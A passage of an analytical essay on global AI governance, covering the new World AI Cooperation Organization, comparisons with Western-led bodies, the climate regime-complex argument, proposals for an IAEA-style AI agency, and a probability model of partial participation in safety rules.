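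WAICO's planned work is fairly technical. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a body for cooperation on communications among post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. It also lists widening access to AI and promoting safe, ethical systems among the organisation's objectives.

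At the Shanghai conference, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, reported these pledges and described WAICO as outside the UN system. The pledges show what a poorer country might hope to gain by joining WAICO, but they are China's own, so they are not evidence that WAICO has a budget.

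The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (2026), China's legislature, approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first state to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China would press ahead with getting the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. Cao and Sun (2026) reported the remarks for Xinhua in *Foreign Ministry: More Countries Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization*. As of early November, the WAICO agreement had many signatories, but the organisation was still being set up.

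The state newspaper Economic Daily defended the quick ratification in *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), arguing that governance is seriously fragmented and badly under-represents developing countries. A new organisation could improve representation, but it is less clear how it would reduce fragmentation, because WAICO adds another body outside the UN and no existing institution has agreed to defer to it.

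### Placing WAICO among fifteen institutions

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues tried to establish how WAICO would differ from what already existed. They coded fifteen institutions and agreements from public documents, recording who may join each one, how much organisational machinery it has and which principles it emphasises. The machinery score runs from 0 to 5. An institution earns a point for each of five things: a published charter, a permanent staff, its own budget, rules for taking decisions and a clear list of members. They combined five of the principles into an index:

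*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

Each principle scores 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much emphasis it receives. Institutions with a positive result lean towards sovereignty and development, while those with a negative result lean towards rights and safety.

| Institution or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | +2.0 | 1 |
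| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | Any state | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 0.0 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | States that meet a capability test | −1.0 | 4 |
| GPAI | States with shared values | −1.0 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | States with shared values | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | EU members | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues found that only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration were open to every state and clearly leaned towards sovereignty and development. The African Union's AI strategy and the BRICS statement lean a similar way but have limited membership. The UN bodies are open to all but give more weight to human rights. Guey and colleagues concluded that a second pole was forming in AI governance and that WAICO was the first organisation built to support it.

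The index's broad ranking is plausible, but a score of zero does not indicate balance. The index adds three principles and subtracts two, so it can run from −2 to +3, and an institution that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's score of +1 could therefore reflect either a lean towards development or an equal emphasis on all five principles. The EU AI Act has the lowest possible score, −2.0.

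The evidence behind the scores also has problems. Guey and colleagues chose the fifteen cases to represent four blocs, so the grouping in the results is unsurprising. They did not test whether different coders would agree, and they named this as a natural next step. They also scored WAICO from a founding statement but several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

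The omission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has become more important since WAICO's founding. The ITU, a UN agency with near-universal membership, works to close the digital divide, so it might seem to occupy WAICO's supposedly empty position already. Guey and colleagues answered that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general rule-maker for AI. But the functions that the RCC attributes to WAICO, especially standards and interoperability, are largely technical too, so the two bodies may turn out to be closer than the June coding implied.

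### Three predictions and the founding

Guey and colleagues made three predictions for readers to check once WAICO took shape. They expected its members to be mostly developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, its founding arrangements to set no political or values-based condition for entry, and its membership to overlap little with GPAI's.

The membership prediction has held so far. According to MITSMR Middle East, 22 of the 29 founders are African or Asian, and no G7 country appears among the members named in official and press reports. The prediction was not risky, however, because reports of the invited states' regions were already circulating in June, and Guey and colleagues acknowledged that they had based their prediction on those reports.

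The evidence on entry conditions supports the same conclusion but is thinner. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement contains no values test, and such a test would be hard to reconcile with signatories that range from Brazil and Indonesia to Iran, Cuba and Belarus. The reference to the UN Charter slightly complicates the contrast with Western bodies, since the Charter's purposes include promoting respect for human rights. WAICO's members have accepted that language, at least formally, without making it a condition of entry.

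Overlap with GPAI is the most informative test of the prediction by Guey and colleagues, because it depended on choices that governments had yet to make. Reports name 25 of the 38 founding members, and two of these, Brazil and Serbia, also belong to GPAI. The remaining 13 could raise the figure. They include eight of the ten original African founders, and Senegal, a GPAI member, could be one of them. Two out of 25 is still a small overlap, as predicted, although Guey and colleagues did not specify how much would have been too much.

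The exceptions cast doubt on the picture of two opposing poles. Georgia signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and the WAICO agreement in 2026. Kazakhstan, whose president offered to host a WAICO regional office, has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips and AI. For these governments, joining one group evidently did not rule out joining the other, and belonging to both gives a state room for forum shopping.

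### Conflict

In 2020, Cihon and colleagues proposed three monitoring questions, about conflict, coordination and the filling of gaps. The institutions differ in their aims and entry rules. GPAI and the Council of Europe look for shared values, while WAICO appears to require only that a member be a state. These different aims do not in themselves make the institutions' rules contradictory, and a government can train officials through WAICO and still follow the OECD principles. AI's main institutions have produced no clash as direct as the one between the plant breeders' convention and the FAO's 1983 Undertaking, partly because many of their commitments are voluntary or vague.

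A real conflict could develop over technical standards. WTO rules on technical barriers to trade generally require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where these exist. If WAICO endorsed one way of testing an AI system and Western regulators relied on another, governments would have to argue about which counted as the international standard, and companies might have to satisfy both. WAICO has not yet shown whether it will write its own standards or adopt those of existing bodies.

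### Coordination

There is solid evidence that the institutions led by Western states coordinate. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention use close versions of it. This makes it less likely that a system falls under one agreement but not another merely because they define AI differently, though it does not make the rules the same.

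The OECD also runs a reporting scheme for the G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, providing administration that the G7 lacks. Since February 2025, companies have been able to publish answers to a common set of questions about how they follow the code. Participation is voluntary. The common questions make companies' answers easier to compare, but companies describe their own conduct, and the scheme does not establish that what they say is true.

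The Council of Europe convention contains a savings clause for EU members. They apply EU rules among themselves on matters the convention covers, provided that this does not undermine the convention's purpose or its full application to other parties. The clause gives much clearer guidance than the preamble to the 2001 seed treaty. Negotiators anticipated the overlap with the EU AI Act and decided in advance which rules would apply between which states.

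The organisations in all three examples share many members, so the examples reveal little about coordination between those organisations and WAICO. A 2025 study from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy covers more of the world. It examined 327 policy documents and press releases published between 2015 and 2024 by Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the African Union and the G20. The study argues that different rules can serve equivalent functions and that effective governance does not require identical rules everywhere. Its examples are supervised trials of new products in the Asia-Pacific, algorithmic safeguards in Southeast Asia and representative datasets in Africa. These measures may share a broad aim, but a representative dataset does not serve the same function as a supervised trial. Institutions can also arrive at similar aims without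 any contact, so the study is better evidence of compatibility than of coordination.

Contact between the UN and WAICO has been mostly diplomatic. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Caixin Global, said the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development. More than 20 countries, including China, had joined a separate UN-initiated network for building AI skills. The UN and WAICO could divide this work or duplicate it, and neither has announced an arrangement to divide it.

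### Gaps

Military AI is the clearest gap in coverage, and governments left much of that gap deliberately. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence, the EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, and the UN panel and Dialogue cover only civilian AI. Neither China's foreign ministry nor the RCC lists military uses among WAICO's aims. Xu's *Global AI Innovative Governance* (2026) describes two tracks in the UN debates, one for talks on autonomous weapons and one for the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital policy.

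States began talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, and had not agreed on a treaty by the end of 2025. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in 2023, but the resulting declarations are voluntary. Governments that wanted to ban landmines also turned to another forum and agreed on a ban there, but the military AI summits have not so far produced one.

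Institutions have done more about the most capable civilian models. The EU AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, and it applies to American and Chinese companies that offer models in Europe. Because these duties depend on a model reaching the European market, a company may be able to avoid them for a system it uses only internally. The G7 code and the Paris Call cover more in principle, but they are voluntary for companies. Several leading American developers signed the Paris Call, which gives it more practical weight than its list of six countries suggests. It still sets no common limit at which a developer must stop, and the United States and China, the two governments with the most power to impose one, did not join.

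## Whether the climate argument for a regime complex holds for AI

Keohane and Victor thought that a coherent, legitimate and flexible comprehensive regime would govern climate change better than a regime complex, but that states would not accept a comprehensive one. In a lecture on the argument in November 2010, Keohane advised making "the best of a bad situation". Whether the argument applies to AI depends on whether AI is in a similar situation.

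### The argument for climate change

Keohane and Victor expected a comprehensive regime only where nearly all the most powerful actors have similar enough interests across a broad issue to demand a single institution. Trade came close for several decades, because GATT members gained directly from lower tariffs and the most-favoured-nation rule extended each concession to all of them. In climate policy, a country pays for its emission cuts now, while the benefits are uncertain, decades away and shared with countries that did nothing. Governments therefore differ widely in what they are willing to do. The Kyoto Protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it.

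Climate change is also several problems at once. Keohane listed four in his lecture: coordinating rules on emissions, compensating countries that bear high costs, adapting to a warmer world, and encouraging inventions whose benefits the inventors cannot fully capture. Some of these problems call for opposite remedies. Cutting emissions requires persuading many reluctant countries to act. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, may be so easy that the task is to stop any one country from doing it alone.

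Finally, Keohane and Victor argued that under uncertainty, loosely linked institutions adapt better than any single treaty that states would accept. Different groups of states can adopt different rules and revise them at different speeds. The Kyoto system was much more rigid. Its Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for emission cuts in developing countries, but studies suggested that two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts. Reform was difficult because many governments could block it. Kazakhstan tried for more than a decade to join the countries that could trade emissions under the protocol, but the procedures kept it out.

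These examples are stronger evidence of the faults of one treaty than of the merits of regime complexes. Keohane and Victor acknowledged that fragmented institutions can also produce gridlock, and that forum shopping could start a race to the bottom. Much of their argument therefore depends on a judgement about what states would accept, and states' positions can change. They wanted the UN climate convention to serve as an umbrella for reporting and broad negotiations, and thought it might become the core of an integrated regime if governments' preferences converged.

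### The climate record

In the abstract of their 2011 article, Keohane and Victor saw "little reason for optimism" that the emerging regime complex would cut emissions fast enough to stop warming at two degrees above pre-industrial levels. Their doubt has been justified so far. In its 2025 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8 degrees of warming this century under existing policies, and 2.3 to 2.5 degrees if governments fully carried out their pledges.

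The projections show that even the best arrangement available can miss its goal. They do not show that a stricter single treaty would have done better, because states might have refused to join it. They also do not isolate the effect of the regime complex, since the pledges come from the Paris Agreement, which is part of the UN convention. Partial success is still useful in climate policy because each fraction of a degree avoided reduces the harm, but it may be much less useful if the aim is to prevent a single AI disaster.

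### Interests and problems in AI

The leading AI powers disagree at least as much as the large emitters do. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty of cooperating to competition. Governments expect AI to bring economic and military advantages, so they distrust one another's intentions. The United States has restricted chip exports to China, and in 2023 a Chinese delegate told the UN Security Council that these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. Even G7 members have disagreed about what kinds of international rules to make.

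However, far fewer states matter in AI than in climate policy. China and the United States together produced only about a third of the world's greenhouse gases in the mid-2010s, so even an agreement between them would have left most emissions untouched. Roberts and colleagues suggest that agreement among China, the EU and the United States may be enough to reduce the key risks from AI. Members of a small group can also watch one another and punish cheating more easily, as Keohane and Victor illustrated with the treaty on North Pacific fur seals.

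The main obstacle to strong AI rules is rivalry between a few governments, which weakens the analogy with climate. If the United States and China changed their policies, a stricter agreement could quickly become possible. A judgement that such an agreement is infeasible may therefore go out of date sooner for AI than for climate.

The climate argument's claim that one subject contains several problems applies more clearly to AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and promoting collective security. It argues that these need different institutions with different members. To widen access to AI, for example, governments could copy Gavi, a partnership that negotiates vaccine prices and shares costs with poorer countries.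 For security, the major military powers might start by agreeing codes of conduct and exchanging information.

Different functions do not always require different institutions, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear facilities. Combining these tasks is useful because the agency can make its help conditional on safeguards. AI presents a similar conflict between widening access and preventing misuse, as the Carnegie Endowment recognises. If one body distributed AI technology and another tried to restrict dangerous uses, they would have to coordinate closely.

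Roberts and colleagues also describe AI as a set of loosely connected problems. They see little need for talks on autonomous weapons to coordinate with technical bodies that write risk-management standards for businesses. They are more worried about duplicated work on general AI principles, and they recommend strengthening existing institutions and the links between them. This is realistic, but many of those institutions start from a weak position. All 193 UNESCO members adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but when Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on its proposed policy tools, and the rest faced no penalty.

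### Adaptation and the six criteria

AI institutions have multiplied quickly. The Carnegie Endowment counts the ability to proceed without a treaty as an advantage of regime complexes, because governments can begin with voluntary principles and tighten them as the technology changes. But adaptation also requires selecting among the new institutions. Keohane and Victor compared the spread of climate institutions to the Cambrian explosion, when many new animal forms appeared rapidly, and they expected governments to try many institutions and keep the few that worked.

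Experimenting with many institutions requires evidence of what works and enough time to correct mistakes. In climate policy, governments can estimate emissions and replace a carbon market that fails to reduce them. In AI, companies hold much of the evidence, and a safety method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. A severe enough disaster would also leave no chance to learn from it. The case for experimenting is therefore strongest where harms are visible and reversible, as with biased hiring software, and weakest for the most capable systems.

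Keohane and Victor did not think flexibility and adaptability came automatically. In their 2010 draft, they proposed six criteria for judging a regime complex and rated the climate institutions of the time low on all six. The table applies the criteria to AI governance institutions in late 2026.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI's institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts are compatible and reinforce one another | Mixed: Western-led bodies coordinate, but their relation to WAICO is unsettled |
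| Accountability | Others can hold actors to standards and penalise failures | Weak outside the EU, because most commitments are voluntary |
| Effectiveness | The rules are appropriate and compliance is reasonable | Little evidence that voluntary rules change conduct |
| Determinacy | The rules have a clear meaning | Low for general principles, higher for EU law |
| Sustainability | Only a large shock would destroy the arrangement | Uncertain, though voluntary bodies cost members little |
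| Epistemic quality | Rules fit scientific knowledge, managers are accountable, and both rules and accountability can change | Developing: the UN has a scientific panel, but companies hold much of the knowledge |

Fairness illustrates the problem of determinacy, since it is compatible with such different policies that it gives a company little guidance. All G20 members endorse it as an AI principle, but Roberts and colleagues point out that the EU has applied it by moving to ban facial recognition, while China permits ethnic-recognition technology in the name of social stability.

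The criteria have no weights or pass mark, and they can conflict. Voluntary promises, for example, may last because they require so little, which improves sustainability but reduces effectiveness. The ratings are therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in the current institutions than for deciding whether to replace them.

### Strategic AI

In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) argues that regime complex theory does not fit state-developed artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means systems that match or exceed human ability across many fields. Max uses "high-AGI" for the systems that states develop for military and intelligence purposes, and "low-AGI" for the commercial systems that companies sell to the public. Max accepts that the governance of commercial AI resembles a regime complex, because it has overlapping standards bodies, regulators and voluntary codes.

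Strategic AI instead has opposing security blocs. In Max's account, NATO and China are trying to gain a military advantage over each other through AI, rather than working on a common problem through different institutions. They lack the shared norms, transparency and means of verification that a regime needs. Max therefore expects cooperation on commercial standards to continue alongside unmanaged military competition, and doubts that better institutional design could change this. Most existing agreements exclude military AI, which is consistent with that forecast.

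But rivalry does not always prevent states from forming a regime. As the Carnegie Endowment recounts, the Soviet Union and the United States set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis, and Cold War opponents exchanged information about their forces and observed each other's military exercises. Both superpowers also supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They could cooperate without fully trusting each other because both wanted to avoid nuclear war.

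Max's main precedent is also out of date. Max draws on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations to argue that trade and energy cooperation can persist through a deep strategic crisis. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led the EU to impose sweeping sanctions and give up most of its Russian gas. Commercial cooperation can evidently survive years of political hostility but may not survive a major war.

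The boundary between commercial and strategic AI is also porous. Max describes how states try to move it, as the United States did in October 2022 when it placed advanced chips under national security controls. Those controls affect both companies and armed forces, so the two areas remain linked. Keohane and Victor treated climate as one regime complex despite its diverse problems because its parts were linked. The more useful lesson from Max is that rules for commercial AI could work well and still leave the most dangerous state projects untouched.

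### Proposals for central oversight

Some advocates want an international authority for those projects. In May 2023 OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. As the Carnegie Endowment describes the plan, the agency would oversee any company or government whose work passed a set level of capability. It could inspect and audit projects, enforce safety standards and restrict the deployment of dangerous systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea.

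The Carnegie Endowment doubts that the nuclear model would work for AI. Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large programmes that even governments struggle to hide, whereas most of AI's ingredients spread easily. Private companies lead AI development and have little commercial reason to slow down. The United States and China are also racing each other, without the fear of mutual destruction that eventually led the nuclear powers to arms control.

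The point about materials is weaker against the 2023 proposal than against an agency for all AI. The Carnegie Endowment makes an exception for the most advanced chips, and developers need very many of them to train the most capable models. Inspectors could start with the data centres that house those chips. The point about fear may also weaken with time. In March 2024 the paper called the existential risk from general AI theoretical "for now", and AI has become far more capable since. Rivalry remains the more serious obstacle, because an agency could do little if the United States or China refused to admit its inspectors.

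A strong agency could be part of a regime complex. Nuclear governance has several institutions, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 members coordinate export controls in line with IAEA safeguards. An AI agency with a narrow mandate could similarly be one elemental regime with unusually strong powers, while other bodies handled standards, development aid and research.

Guterres left the choice of structure open in his latest appeal. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Such a framework could create a new agency or set minimum rules for existing bodies to apply, much as Keohane and Victor wanted the UN climate convention to serve as an umbrella. A year is a short time, given how long governments took to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol and bring it into force. They could more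 easily agree on principles in that time than give independent overseers access to secret projects.

### Partial participation

A regime complex allows willing states to proceed without the others. Whether this is enough depends on how much damage the states that stay out can do. The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes problems in which the outcome depends on everyone's combined effort from those in which it depends on the weakest link. Cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort problem, because the climate responds to total emissions. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

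To help place AI between the two, suppose that ten countries emit equal amounts of greenhouse gas and nine of them halve their emissions. Total emissions fall by 45 per cent, only slightly less than the 50 per cent they would have fallen if the tenth country had taken part.

Now suppose that ten countries each host one AI project, and that each project has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

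*1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3 per cent*

If nine of the ten countries make their projects completely safe, only the tenth country's 2 per cent risk remains. Partial participation works well here, even though a single failure would be a disaster for everyone.

The benefit disappears if all nine projects move to the unregulated country and continue unchanged, because the joint risk returns to 18.3 per cent. If only three move, the risk is 7.8 per cent. The rules could even increase the risk: if all nine move and weaker supervision there doubles the risk of every project to 4 per cent, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 33.5 per cent. In this example, partial rules fail mainly because projects move. Emission rules have the same weakness, since factories can move too, but an AI company can copy its software far more easily than a steelmaker can move a steelworks, although it still needs chips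 and electricity at the new site.

The example also assumes that the projects are equally dangerous and fail independently. If the project outside the rules has a 50 per cent chance of disaster and the other nine have 2 per cent each, the joint risk is 58.3 per cent, and making the nine safe only reduces it to 50 per cent. This is close to a true weakest-link problem. If all ten projects instead had a 2 per cent risk from the same faulty method and could only fail together, the joint risk would also be 2 per cent, and fixing nine of them would not lower it.

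States inside an agreement can try to prevent displacement by denying outsiders something they need. Keohane and Victor cite the 1970s rules on oil pollution from ships. Compliance rose sharply once participating states could bar offending ships from major ports. For climate, they propose border taxes on goods from countries with weaker emission rules, and note that developing countries would veto such taxes in any comprehensive treaty. A smaller group can sometimes enforce rules that a universal body would not adopt.

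For AI, the nearest equivalent to a port is the supply of advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that companies in the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan designed and produced more than 90 per cent of specialised AI chips. If these five suppliers acted together, they could refuse chips to any project that rejected the safety rules. They are not acting together, because the United States uses export controls against China, which has a strong reason to develop substitutes.

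According to the Carnegie Endowment, nuclear suppliers could impose strict conditions on countries that wanted civilian nuclear technology because those countries had no alternative provider. But if Western governments now attach strict conditions to advanced AI, poorer countries may turn to China instead. An agreement on AI safety therefore depends less on how many states join than on whether its members control the chips and models that outsiders would need. A pact between the United States and China alone could do more to prevent displacement than one among a hundred other states.
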